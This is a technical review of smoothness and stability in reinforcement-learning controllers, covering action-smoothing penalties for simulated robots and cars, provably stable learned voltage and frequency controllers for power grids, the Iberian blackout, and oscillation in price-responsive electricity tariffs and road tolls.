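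A separate test by Ahn and colleagues avoids much of this problem. They gradually strengthened three methods and compared returns at the same smoothness. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing, the temporal term of CAPS, used alone, kept much more return than its spatial term or LipsNet++.

Independent evidence also supports penalising changes in action over time. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen tested such penalties with TD3 on ten tasks in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*. In one version, the penalty was zero for the first 60% of training and then rose steadily. The mean squared change in action fell by between 66% and 99%, while the average return changed by no more than about 3% on any task. They used the same penalty weight for every task, after rescaling the rewards.

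Their results give less support to the rising weight itself. The rising weight gave smoother actions on nine tasks than a constant weight set at half its final value, but the constant weight gave a higher return on six. The benefit of raising the weight probably depends on how easily an early penalty stops the agent from finding a good strategy.

For simulated robots with graded actions, a penalty on changes over time is the best-supported choice, and CATS is the strongest version tested so far. The order of the other methods is much less certain. Three of the five tasks in the newest comparison involve simulated legs, so even CATS may do worse on slow systems such as buildings. *POISE*, which is newer still, smooths the critic instead of the policy. Its large improvements came with TD3, so they cannot be ranked directly against results with PPO and SAC.

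### The cost of training and tuning

Ahn and colleagues measured how much six methods lengthened PPO training for the walker. CATS added 19.8%, and the other five added between 28.6% and 83.5%.

Tuning a smoothing method can take far more computing time than the method adds to a single training run. Trying eight configurations requires at least eight training runs, and each configuration needs several runs if results vary by chance. CATS has one hyperparameter to tune and most of the others have three or four, which may matter more in practice than the difference in training time. Filters and rate limits add almost no computation, but engineers still have to choose their strength and retest the closed loop.

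### When smoothing makes the response too slow or too weak

A steady action is dangerous when a sudden change in conditions requires an abrupt response. Shamass's experiments show that this danger can arise even without a delay. The method in *ZAPS-DA* trains a second network to imitate a smoothed copy of the original agent's actions. Because the smoothing is applied to recorded data, it can use actions from before and after each moment, which avoids the lag of an ordinary filter. After training, the second network drives the car from the current observation alone.

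Shamass normally smoothed the steering over 17 steps (1.7 seconds) and the throttle and brake over 7. When the throttle and brake also used 17 steps, 39% of trips ended in a crash, compared with 13% for the original agent on the same trips. The share that reached the destination fell from 84% to 55%.

The smoothing method fits a curve to each stretch of actions, and a longer window weakens brief braking more. If the agent brakes fully for 0.3 seconds and otherwise does nothing, the smoothed brake command peaks at 90% of full strength with the 7-step window but only 39% with the 17-step window. The 17-step network therefore learned to brake too gently when traffic ahead slowed down, which explains the crashes.

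Some of this danger remained with the shorter window. Shamass compared the method with two retuned versions of CAPS, using three training runs and 450 test trips for each:

| Method | Reduction in steering jitter | Reached the destination | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | none | 83% | 9% |
| CAPS, automatic randomness bonus | 2.0-fold | 93% | 7% |
| CAPS, fixed randomness bonus | 3.2-fold | 86% | 12% |
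| *ZAPS-DA* | 14.7-fold | 80% | 14% |

The smoothest method crashed most often, and its crash rate was higher than ordinary SAC's in all three training runs. Shamass treats the increase as real, though three runs is a small sample. The mildest smoothing had the fewest crashes, but that difference could be due to chance.

*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot arm, which completed its task in 96.0% of attempts with weak CAPS penalties and 73.3% with strong ones. The strong penalties reduced two measures of rough movement by 27% and 35%, counting only successful attempts.

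Average return can hide a slow or weak response to emergencies if emergencies are rare in training. A better test introduces a sudden change, such as a car braking ahead, and measures how quickly and how strongly the agent responds. If the response is too weak, engineers can smooth some actions less than others, as Shamass did with the brake, or vary the amount of smoothing with the situation, as policy inertia does.

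## Does a smooth policy keep a power grid stable?

Grid operators have to keep voltage and frequency close to their rated values as supply and demand change. Voltage drives current through the wires. It varies from place to place, and in local networks it should stay within 5% of its rated value. Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, either 50 or 60 depending on the country. It is almost the same across a grid and falls when demand exceeds generation. Operators also decide how much power each generator and battery supplies, which is called dispatch. Researchers have trained policies for voltage control, frequency control and dispatch.

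### A gentle controller that makes voltage swings grow

Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can also supply or absorb reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Suppose the voltage is too high by e, and an inverter responds by reducing its reactive power by k·e. If each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by X, the next deviation is (1 − Xk)·e. As with the one-line controller, the deviation dies out only if the slope k is between 0 and 2/X. When X is 5, the limit is 0.4, so even a gentle slope of 0.5 makes the deviation grow. A deviation of 1% becomes −1.5%, 2.3%, −3.4% and then 5.1% after the fourth correction, which puts the voltage outside the permitted range.

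Inverters also affect each other's voltage. Suppose two neighbours each change their own voltage by 1 per unit of reactive power and the other's by 0.9. Either alone could safely use a slope of 1.5, which gives a factor of −0.5. But if both respond to the same rise in voltage with that slope, their combined effect on each voltage is 1.9, the factor is −1.85, and the swings grow. With ten such neighbours, the combined effect is 9.1 and the largest safe slope falls to about 0.22.

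For a whole network, X becomes a matrix that describes how reactive power at each bus (connection point) changes the voltage at every other bus. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax(X), is the largest factor by which the matrix multiplies any pattern of deviations, such as the 1.9 for two neighbours. If every inverter has the same slope, that slope must be below

2 / λmax(X)

### Building the limit into the network

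A single limit for all inverters is often stricter than necessary. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, prove that a separate limit for each inverter (k₁, k₂ and so on) also keeps the voltages stable near their target if 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of these limits is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). They choose the limits with the largest product so that training can search the widest range of policies.

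In one example, a unit of reactive power at a bus moves that bus's own voltage by 0.20 at the first bus and 0.97 at the second, and moves the other bus's voltage by 0.16. The uniform limit is 2.0 for both. The limits with the largest product are about 7.3 for the first bus and 1.5 for the second, which is much looser than the uniform limit at the first bus and a little tighter at the second, more sensitive one.

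The team built these limits into the neural networks instead of penalising violations. Each network's only input is the voltage at its own bus, and its output is zero when the voltage is on target. As the deviation grows, more units become active, and each adds its weight to the slope. If the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.6, the slope is 0.3 for small deviations, 0.8 for medium ones and 0.2 for large ones. Training can set the weights to any values that keep these running totals between zero and the limit, so the output always rises with the voltage but never too steeply.

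Cui and colleagues tested the method on a simulated local network with 33 buses. The cost added up the voltage deviations and a small charge for each adjustment. A network trained without the limits made the voltages swing widely, although such swings are costly. The team showed one such case and did not measure how often it happens. The average costs of the stable controllers were:

| Controller | Average cost |
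|---|---|
| Best linear controller | 0.44 |
| Neural network, uniform limit | 0.38 |
| Neural network, optimised limits | 0.36 |

The optimised limits cut the cost by about 5% compared with the uniform limit and 18% compared with the linear controller. Three quarters of the improvement over the linear controller came from allowing a curved response, and the rest came from optimising the limits.

### Proving stability with a quantity that always falls

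Eigenvalues describe behavior near the resting point. To cover larger disturbances, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that falls at every step. For a single bus, e² works because each step multiplies it by (1 − Xk)², which is below 1 exactly when the slope k is between 0 and 2/X. If the slope varies with e but stays within these limits, e² still falls at every step.

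Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, use a different rule that does not need a fixed limit on the slope. Each inverter has a learned function φ that maps voltage to a target reactive power. At every step, the inverter moves a fraction ε of the way from its current reactive power to the target. If φ never increases with voltage and has a finite Lipschitz constant, a small enough ε makes the loop stable even if φ is steep.

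With X = 5 and a slope of 0.5, which was unstable under the earlier rule, setting ε = 0.2 multiplies the distance from the resting point by 0.3 at each step. However, the resting point is no longer exactly on target. A disturbance that would otherwise raise the voltage by 1% leaves it 0.29% too high, whereas the rule used by Cui and colleagues keeps correcting until the deviation is gone.

### Controllers that share their readings

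A controller that measures only its own voltage cannot detect whether neighbouring inverters need voltage support. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) extended the rule to inverters that exchange voltage readings. They multiply the change in each inverter's target by the change in its voltage, and require the sum of these products over all inverters to be zero or negative. Each target no longer has to fall as its own voltage rises.

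Suppose two inverters both use the target −(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are their voltage deviations. If v₁ rises by 1 and v₂ falls by 2, both targets rise by 1. The first inverter then supplies more reactive power even though its own voltage has risen, because it is helping to support the second, whose voltage fell by a larger amount. The older condition would forbid this. The new condition allows it because multiplying each voltage change by its target change gives 1 and −2, which sum to −1.

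To guarantee this condition, the team trains neural networks that can represent only convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. The targets are minus the slopes of these functions. Since the slope of a convex function never falls in the direction of movement, the sum is never positive.

The proof uses a weighted sum of squared deviations as its Lyapunov function and shows that it falls at every step if ε is below both 1 and

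2 / (1 + L²·‖X‖²)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the targets and ‖X‖ is the norm of the grid's matrix. Smoothness therefore matters only in combination with the grid's sensitivity. For the single bus with a slope of 0.5 and X = 5, the formula allows ε up to 0.28, while the true limit is 0.57, so the guarantee is safe but makes the controller slower than necessary.

The team trained the controllers to imitate optimal settings computed in advance, rather than with reinforcement learning. They tested them on a model of a university campus grid with 49 buses and 13 solar generators. The cost for one day combined voltage deviations and power losses:

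| Information available to each controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| No control | 2.38 |
| Own voltage only | 0.77 |
| Readings from a small group | 0.76 |
| Readings from a large group | 0.72 |
| Readings from all 13 inverters | 0.70 |
| Optimum, with full knowledge of the grid | 0.46 |

Full communication cut the cost by 9% compared with no communication, but closed less than a quarter of the gap to the optimum. Most of the benefit came from having any control at all. Measurement errors of 1% raised the cost by less than half a percent.

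### Frequency control

Automatic controllers respond to a change in frequency within seconds. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) builds on an existing method. Each controller keeps a running total, s, of its frequency error and adjusts that total by comparing costs with its neighbours. The totals can stop changing only when the frequency returns to its rated value and another unit of power costs the same everywhere.

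They train a neural network to turn s into a power adjustment, to limit both the largest frequency deviation and the cost. The loop is stable if the adjustment is zero at s = 0, always rises with s and has a finite Lipschitz constant. Unlike the voltage rule of Cui and colleagues, this one sets no particular limit on the slope, because the model assumes that controllers act continuously and without delay. A digital controller that acts in steps would again have a limit on its slope.

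### What the guarantees assume

| Guarantee | Grid model | Timing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local voltage control, Cui and colleagues | linearised; stable near the target | all readings are current | X is known and fixed |
| Communicating voltage control, Yuan and colleagues | linearised; stable from any starting voltage | delay counts as an outside error | X is known and fixed; any communication links |
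| Frequency control, Jiang and colleagues | nonlinear, with no line losses and constant voltages | continuous and immediate | fixed lines; all controllers linked, directly or through others |

The voltage guarantee of Yuan and colleagues holds only near the resting point under the full nonlinear equations. The voltage proofs also treat generation and demand as constant while the controllers settle, and the frequency proof treats voltages as constant. None of these proofs covers an event that changes voltage and frequency at the same time, such as the sudden loss of a large power station.

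Delay can undo the voltage guarantees. With one step of delay, the limit for the rule used by Cui and colleagues falls from 2/λmax(X) to 1/λmax(X), as it did for the one-line controller. Yuan and colleagues prove that bounded errors, including those from late messages, cause only bounded deviations, but the voltage can still swing forever within those bounds. For the single bus above, ε = 0.27 is within their limit. If readings arrive three steps late, each swing is about 23% larger than the last until the inverter reaches its maximum reactive power, and the voltage never settles.

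Changes to the network can also make a stable policy unstable. Operators often reconfigure local grids, for example by supplying a street through a different line. If this doubles X from 1 to 2, a slope of 1.5 that used to halve the deviation at every step now doubles it. Cui and colleagues suggest estimating X from smart-meter data, but if the network has changed since the estimate was made, the limits based on it may no longer keep the grid stable.

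### Dispatch, wear and swings between regions

Dispatch decisions are less frequent than voltage corrections, so erratic actions mostly raise costs and cause wear. Generators have ramp limits, which cap how fast their output can change, and repeated switching can damage equipment. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) included both concerns in *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated tasks they designed with European grid operators. An agent runs a grid for a month in five-minute steps. After disconnecting a line, it must wait for a cooldown period to end before reconnecting it.

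These rules stop an agent from switching the same line at every step, but it can still keep switching different lines. The reward penalizes changes in generation but barely penalizes switching, although engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch safely. The team also tested simple rules borrowed from operators, such as reconnecting lines and otherwise taking no action, and these greatly improved every algorithm's performance.

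Generators can also swing against each other. Those in one region speed up while those in another slow down, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. The damping ratio measures how quickly such a swing fades. It is zero for a swing that stays the same size and negative for one that grows.

In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (August 2026) trained PPO agents to keep lines from overloading while raising the damping ratio of the slowest-fading swing. At each step, the agent could switch a line, change a generator's power or voltage setting, or do nothing. It moved the grid to conditions in which a future swing would fade faster, rather than counteracting swings as they happened.

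The team tested the agents on a simulated grid with nine buses and randomly changing demand. All five training runs with the damping reward earned more reward than any of the five without it, and almost no lines overloaded in either case. In the test case with the highest damping, the damping ratio was 15.4%, compared with 7.8% without intervention. After three cycles, a swing shrinks to 5% of its original size at the higher ratio and 23% at the lower. In all 20 further comparisons, the short circuit could last longer on the better-damped grid before the generators fell out of step.

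The study gives much less information about how steady the agent's own actions were. The reward includes a penalty based on how much each action changes a setting. Raising a generator's output by 50 megawatts and lowering it again therefore incurs twice the penalty of raising it once. Line switching is not penalized. The team reported how often the agents used each kind of action, but not how often they reversed a recent one, so it is unclear whether the agents chattered.

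### A battery that smooths solar power

Clouds can change a solar plant's output very quickly. At one site in Vermont, output changed by up to 88% of the plant's capacity in one minute, while many grid rules allow only 10%. A battery can cover the difference. In *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (November 2026), Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi trained a PPO agent to do this with as small a battery as possible.

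The agent cannot break the ramp limit as long as the battery is large enough. Suppose a 200-kilowatt plant has been supplying 150 kilowatts when a cloud cuts its solar output to 90. The limit allows a change of 20 kilowatts per minute, so the plant must now supply between 130 and 170 kilowatts, with 40 to 80 of that coming from the battery. The software calculates the battery's range every minute, narrows it if the battery is nearly full or empty, and lets the agent choose only within it.

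In simulations with measured solar data from three sites, the agent needed 9% to 10% less peak battery power and 48% to 63% less energy capacity than a conventional controller that acts only when the limit is about to be broken. With a looser limit of 20% per minute, however, the agent needed more energy capacity than the conventional controller at the site where the team tested this.

Omidi and colleagues measured how fast the plant's output changed and how large the battery had to be. They did not measure how much the battery's power changed from minute to minute, or how often it switched between charging and discharging. The reward did not penalise these swings, and a ramp limit alone does not prevent them. If solar output is steady at 160 kilowatts, the battery could make the plant's output alternate between 150 and 170 kilowatts every minute without breaking the limit. The agent also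 used the battery when the solar output was already within the limit, while the conventional controller left it idle. The smoother output may therefore come with more battery wear.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and uneven stabilising capabilities.

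The oscillations came first, and the operators' response to them contributed to the voltage problem. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an account of the panel's earlier factual report, the operators reduced exports from Spain to France, connected more power lines in southern Spain and changed how a direct-current link to France operated. These steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power.

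By 12:32 there were no notable oscillations, and the main grid's voltage was still below 420 kilovolts, compared with a nominal 400. Then several large generators disconnected. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further, which can cause automatic protection to disconnect other generators. The final collapse was therefore mainly a runaway rise in voltage, like the unstable loop that grows without changing sign. Measuring only the oscillations at 12:32 would not have revealed the danger.

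The panel did not list learned controllers among the causes. The accounts describe decisions by human operators, weaknesses in conventional voltage control, and automatic protection. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes the association's president as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. It also reports that protection in rooftop solar inverters disconnected some units, and that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied wrongdoing.

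The blackout shows that a reward for damping could miss high voltage, but it is not evidence that learned policies are dangerous. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the blackout as a reason to consider several goals at once, yet their reward has no term for high voltage. The agent's main safeguard is a limit on the generators' voltage settings. Their tests do not show how the agent would handle a case where better damping pushes voltages elsewhere on the grid towards their limits.

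Spain has since given more plants a role in voltage control. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that by the end of October 2026 Red Eléctrica had cleared 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to provide it, out of 32.5 gigawatts that could. Operators have to check how the controllers behave together, whether they are learned or conventional. Under the simple rule with a uniform slope, adding a controller can lower the safe limit but never raise it.

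### From simulation to operating grids

The learned grid controllers described above, including the two from 2026, have run only in simulation. The battery agent is the closest to practice because it used measured solar data, though its battery was simulated.

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that training or testing on real systems was rare and mostly limited to low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings. They point out that restricting an agent's actions is easy, but ensuring that the grid's next state is safe is much harder. The battery agent avoids most of this difficulty because the plant's output follows directly from the battery's power. Voltages across a network depend on many other devices, so a controller that satisfies every limit in a model may still violate one on the real grid.

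According to Marchesini and colleagues, operators still change the grid's layout by hand, relying largely on what has worked before. A single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations, so even on a modest grid an agent has far more options than people can compare. The team thinks simulators must become more realistic before agents can take over these decisions.

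## What happens when agents set tariffs that users respond to?

When a policy sets a price, the system it controls includes people and their devices. A higher electricity tariff reduces demand, lower demand makes electricity cheaper to supply, and the next tariff falls. Demand then rises again, which pushes the following tariff back up. The price may settle where supply and demand match, or it may keep overshooting that point even if nothing else in the market changes.

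### When a price deviation grows

Roozbehani and colleagues modelled customers who pay the wholesale price, the price at which power stations sell their output. The system operator, which matches generation to demand, doesn't know how customers will react to a new price. In the simplest version, the operator assumes they will use as much electricity as in the previous period. It then sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of demand.

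What happens next depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose that a 1% price rise always lowers demand by a% and raises the amount producers supply by b%. Demand at price p is then A·p^(−a) and supply is B·p^b, where A and B are constants. Each new price has to bring forth enough supply to meet the demand seen at the old price:

B·p(t+1)^b = A·p(t)^(−a)

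At the balanced price p*, supply equals demand, so B·p*^b = A·p*^(−a). Dividing the first equation by the second, taking logarithms and writing x(t) for log(p(t)/p*) gives

x(t+1) = −(a/b)·x(t)

Each update therefore multiplies the deviation by minus the ratio of consumers' to producers' elasticity. As with the one-line controller, the deviation dies out if this ratio is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A price that starts 10% too high develops as follows:

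| Update | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10% | +10% |
| 1 | −7.3% | −10.8% |
| 2 | +6.3% | +14.7% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −15.2% |
| 4 | +4.0% | +21.9% |
| 12 | +0.7% | +134% |

Most US real-time markets update every five minutes, so twelve updates take an hour. The producers' elasticity matters because, if supply barely responds to price, a small change in demand requires a large change in price.

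In real markets, both elasticities vary with the price. If the ratio is below 1 at every price, the price settles from any starting point. A market can still be stable if the ratio exceeds 1 at some prices.

One of the team's examples combines a supply elasticity of 1, flexible demand with an elasticity of 2, and a fixed block of demand that ignores the price. Without the fixed block, the ratio is 2 and deviations grow. With a block of 0.25 units, half of the demand at the balanced price is fixed, so total demand responds half as strongly and the ratio there falls to 1. The team proves that the market is stable with a slightly larger block of 0.3, although the ratio still approaches 2 at very low prices, where almost all demand is flexible.

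The model leaves out much of a real grid. Lines never get congested, generators have no capacity limits, reserves are always available at the same cost as ordinary generation, and supply involves no uncertainty. Producers and consumers also take the price as given, so nobody tries to manipulate it. The team notes that limits on how fast consumers can change their demand would be stabilising.

Random shocks make prices fluctuate even in a stable market. The team's upper limit on incremental volatility, the average step-to-step change, is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio). Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the limit fivefold, though actual volatility may stay well below it.

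Their simulations match the theory. In one market, the team cut fixed demand to 7.5% of its usual level and let price-sensitive customers make up the rest. Total price movement over a day, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 51 times as large as without real-time pricing. In a second market with different production costs, fixed demand was 70% of its usual level, and demand moved only 2.3 times as much as without real-time pricing.

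### Smaller price steps and auctions

A simple remedy is to move the tariff only part of the way to its new value. If it moves a fraction w of the way on a logarithmic scale, each update multiplies the deviation by 1 − w·(1 + ratio). At a ratio of 1.2, moving halfway gives a factor of −0.1, so a 10% deviation shrinks to about 1% in one update.

This is a low-pass filter. The same kind of filter made the one-line controller overshoot because that controller's corrections add up, but it helps here because each new tariff replaces the old one. However, the tariff now takes longer to follow a real change in costs, and somebody has to cover the difference until it catches up.

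Making better use of past demand helps only to a limited extent. Predicting demand from the average of the last two periods raises the largest stable ratio from 1 to 2, but only for small deviations. In simulations, Roozbehani and colleagues found no linear forecast that stabilised the market from every starting price once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

The same condition appears when a utility negotiates a price before anyone uses electricity. In the simplest procedure in *Multi-scale Transactive Control In Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Chassin, 2017), the utility proposes a price, customers reply with a quantity, and the utility answers with a new price. With price plotted against quantity, the offers converge only if the supply curve is flatter than the demand curve or, equivalently, if the elasticity ratio is below 1 where the curves cross.

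An auction avoids these repeated rounds. In Olympic and Columbus, two US field demonstrations that Chassin describes, customers bid the price above which they would give up electricity for the next five minutes. The utility could then calculate the price at which supply met demand instead of reacting to customers' earlier behavior. Chassin argues that removing this delay eliminates a significant source of instability.

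### How automated devices move together

Most people do not check the electricity price every few minutes, so their short-term elasticity is low. A battery or car charger can check it constantly and respond to tiny differences. Roozbehani and colleagues expect such devices to raise the elasticity of demand, and with it the ratio. The researchers see little danger while few customers pay real-time prices, because everyone else's demand does not respond to those prices.

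Automated devices also tend to respond to prices in the same way as each other. The cost of charging a battery is the price multiplied by the power. This is linear in the power, so, as with the linear costs discussed earlier, the cheapest plan is bang-bang, meaning that the battery charges at full power in the cheapest hours and not at all in the others. If thousands of batteries receive the same prices, they all start charging together. This is called herding, and the new peak in demand that it creates is called a rebound peak.

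Field trials have found such peaks. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) summarises a British trial with 708 home-battery installations in low-income households. Electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and the average household's imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews six empirical studies on electric cars. Five found a new peak, one of them only under a tariff with fixed cheap hours.

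In the British trial, the cheap hours were set in advance and did not change in response to the new peak. The result is strong evidence of herding, but not of price and demand repeatedly driving each other up and down. The evidence for that sustained oscillation comes from models and simulations.

### What happens when the price reacts to the herd

Most simulations of herding also assume that charging does not affect prices. Among those Hirth reviewed, none of the 18 home-battery simulations and only four of the 38 electric-car simulations let charging affect the wholesale price. This assumption is reasonable for one household but not for millions of batteries, which raise the price in the hours when they charge.

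Hirth simulated 100 German households on one local grid, using prices and weather from 2025, and compared the two assumptions. Half of the households owned a battery in the first study and a price-controlled car in the second. The table shows how much they raised the import peak, measured as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours:

| Devices | Prices don't react | Prices react |
|---|---|---|
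| Home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Electric cars, adjusted for higher consumption | +260% | +5% |
| Electric cars, not adjusted | +324% | +24% |

The adjustment removes the growth that would occur if the peak rose in line with the cars' extra electricity use. This helps in judging the effect of price-controlled charging, but a grid planner needs the unadjusted figure because a transformer has to carry the whole load.

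*An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (Hirth, 2026) explains the difference between the two columns. If prices do not react, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour. Fifty 4-kilowatt batteries would then add 200 kilowatts to the local load.

If prices do react, batteries throughout the country fill the night-time dip in demand until the price is the same in every hour in which they charge. Suppose national demand, after subtracting wind and solar power, falls steadily to a minimum and then rises at the same rate r. The batteries' charging fills a triangle of height D and width 2D/r. Its area, D²/r, must equal the total energy E that they need, so the highest national charging power is

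D = √(r·E)

On the most critical night in the home-battery study, r was 3.9 gigawatts per hour and E was 76 gigawatt-hours, which gives a D of about 17 gigawatts. Split equally among 190,000 similar local grids, that is 91 kilowatts each. The other night-time load of 68 kilowatts brings the total for each grid to 159 kilowatts, which is less than the old evening peak of 169. The full simulation gave a total of 163 kilowatts.

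Local concentration also matters. If only half as many grids have batteries, with the same number in each, the national energy E halves and D falls by a factor of √2. Each remaining grid takes twice as large a share of D, so local charging rises by a factor of √2, to about 128 kilowatts, and the total of 196 kilowatts exceeds the old peak. Because the national price responds to the national fleet, it cannot keep the total below the old peak in a neighbourhood that has far more batteries than average.

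The car simulations show the same effect. When only a quarter of the local grids had price-controlled cars, the adjusted import peak rose by about three quarters, even though prices reacted. In the extreme case of a single grid, the price does not react at all, and the whole rebound peak returns.

### Why both results can hold

Roozbehani and colleagues found that price feedback can destabilise a market, while Hirth found that it removes most rebound peaks. The results are compatible because they come from different kinds of model. Roozbehani and colleagues follow a price from one update to the next, with customers responding after each price is set. Hirth calculates prices and charging together so that they are consistent with each other. This gives the market's equilibrium, but it does not show whether a particular way of setting prices would reach it.

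Suppose 1,000 identical batteries each need 4 kilowatt-hours (4 megawatt-hours in total) and can charge in either of two night hours. If none of them charged, electricity would cost €50 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and €51 in the second. Each megawatt-hour of charging raises the price in that hour by €1.

The consistent solution is to charge 2.5 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 1.5 in the second, so that both prices are €52.50. But suppose the retailer, the company that sells electricity to households, assumes each day that yesterday's pattern will repeat. If every battery charged in the first hour yesterday, today's prices are €54 and €51, and every battery moves to the second hour. Tomorrow's prices are then €50 and €55, and the batteries all move back to the first. Charging peaks at 4 megawatts every night instead of 2.5.

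Hirth acknowledges this problem. When prices are equal across hours, identical batteries have no reason to divide their charging in the way that keeps them equal. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, all the batteries move to it. The simulations avoid the resulting flips by assuming that retailers predict the response correctly and households carry out the planned split. A retailer that controls the batteries directly could make this happen.

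Differences between batteries also help, because a small price gap then moves only some of them. If the retailer in the example still repeats yesterday's pattern, the flips die out when a gap of €1 moves less than 0.5 megawatt-hours out of the more expensive hour. The response therefore has to be weak as well as gradual, and how weak depends on how the retailer updates its prices.

Retailers have a financial reason to predict the response, since they pay for the shortfall if they buy too little electricity for the cheap hours. Traders can also profit by correcting retailers' mistakes. But Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet anticipate how price-responsive cars will behave. The simulations are good evidence that spreading devices evenly can prevent large rebound peaks, but weaker evidence that today's markets would avoid them.

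### What a learning tariff-setter adds

A learned policy could improve on the operator in Roozbehani and colleagues' model by learning how customers respond, but it could also make the loop less stable. Suppose the policy raises the tariff by m% whenever demand rises by 1%. In the constant-elasticity example, each update then multiplies a price deviation by −a·m, where a is the elasticity of demand. If a is 0.6, a policy with m = 1 is stable, but one with m = 2 multiplies deviations by −1.2, so they grow. If customers later buy batteries and a doubles to 1.2, the unchanged policy with m = 1 becomes unstable too.

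Song and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Optimal Pricing of Demand Response*, trained agents to set hourly retail prices for three and then 30 simulated customers. The reward combined the provider's profit with the customers' bills and their dissatisfaction at using less. Agents trained with their method earned more reward than agents trained with several standard algorithms, including PPO, and the resulting prices were higher at peak hours.

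These experiments provide little evidence about oscillation. Song and Zhao use "stability" to mean that each training update changes the policy only slightly. They report rewards, prices, profits and reductions in demand, but not how much prices changed from hour to hour. The reward does not penalise such changes.

The model also excludes the feedback that could cause instability. The wholesale price is a fixed input, so lower demand does not make electricity cheaper. Customers use less electricity in an hour when the price is high, but they do not shift that use to another hour, so the agent's prices cannot cause a rebound peak.

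### Tolls that might never stop rising

Road tolls pose a similar problem, since drivers respond by changing their route or departure time. In *Dynamic network congestion pricing based on deep reinforcement learning*, Sato, Seo and Fuse (2022) trained agents to adjust the tolls for each bottleneck and time slot from day to day. The reward was higher when drivers spent less time in queues. Simulated drivers chose their trips based on the previous day's costs and changed them only if the expected saving was large enough.

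The team feared that tolls might keep rising wherever the queue had almost disappeared. If a toll of 5 is enough to remove a queue, a toll of 10 removes it too and earns the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to choose the lower toll. Random changes during training could push the toll upwards, and the high reward might reinforce them.

The team therefore freezes the toll and stops learning from a time slot whenever the average waiting time around it is below a threshold. This works like a dead band, since small queues cause no change in the toll. But a toll that is already too high then cannot fall while the road stays clear. A small penalty on the toll would give the agent an incentive to lower it.

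In a simulated road network, the trained agents steadily reduced total travel time over about 40 days. The team also compared four methods on three parallel routes. An earlier method based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available toll change, nearly eliminated the queues, but the waiting time then oscillated. The team suggests that the oscillation occurred because the method changed tolls in fixed steps and did not freeze them. This is plausible but untested, since the Q-learning experiment also used a different model of how drivers adapt.

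In a climate-negotiation simulator where learning agents set tariffs on imports, the tariffs barely affected the agents' reward, so training gave the agents almost no incentive to choose one tariff over another. The learned tariffs are therefore weak evidence about good trade policy, and jumps in them would not show that changing tariffs abruptly is useful.

### A pricing method with a convergence proof

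Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Load Management of Distribution Systems via Online Dynamic Pricing*, address the feedback loop directly. Their method sets the next day's price for every 15 minutes, giving 96 prices, to reduce the peak load from electric cars. It observes only the cars' total demand. Each day it does three things:

1. It compares the latest changes in prices and demand, and updates its estimate of how each price affects demand throughout the day.
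2. It uses this estimate to move the prices a small step in the direction that should lower the peak, while keeping the total cost of charging close to what it would be under an existing tariff.
3. It adds small random changes to the prices so that it can keep learning how drivers respond.

The team simulated 336 cars charging at a workplace for 121 days. Over the last 14 days, the average daily peak was 466 kilowatts, 25% below the 624 kilowatts under the existing tariff. A benchmark that had full information about every car, but was calculated for a fixed daily charging pattern, reached 407 kilowatts.

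They also prove that a version of the method converges to prices that, to a first approximation, no small permitted change would improve, though these may not be the best prices overall. The proof replaces the peak and the cars' strict charging limits with smooth approximations, and it requires the price steps to shrink towards zero. In the simulations, the team kept the original peak and limits and used a constant step size chosen by trial and error. They say a constant step typically leaves small fluctuations around the solution.

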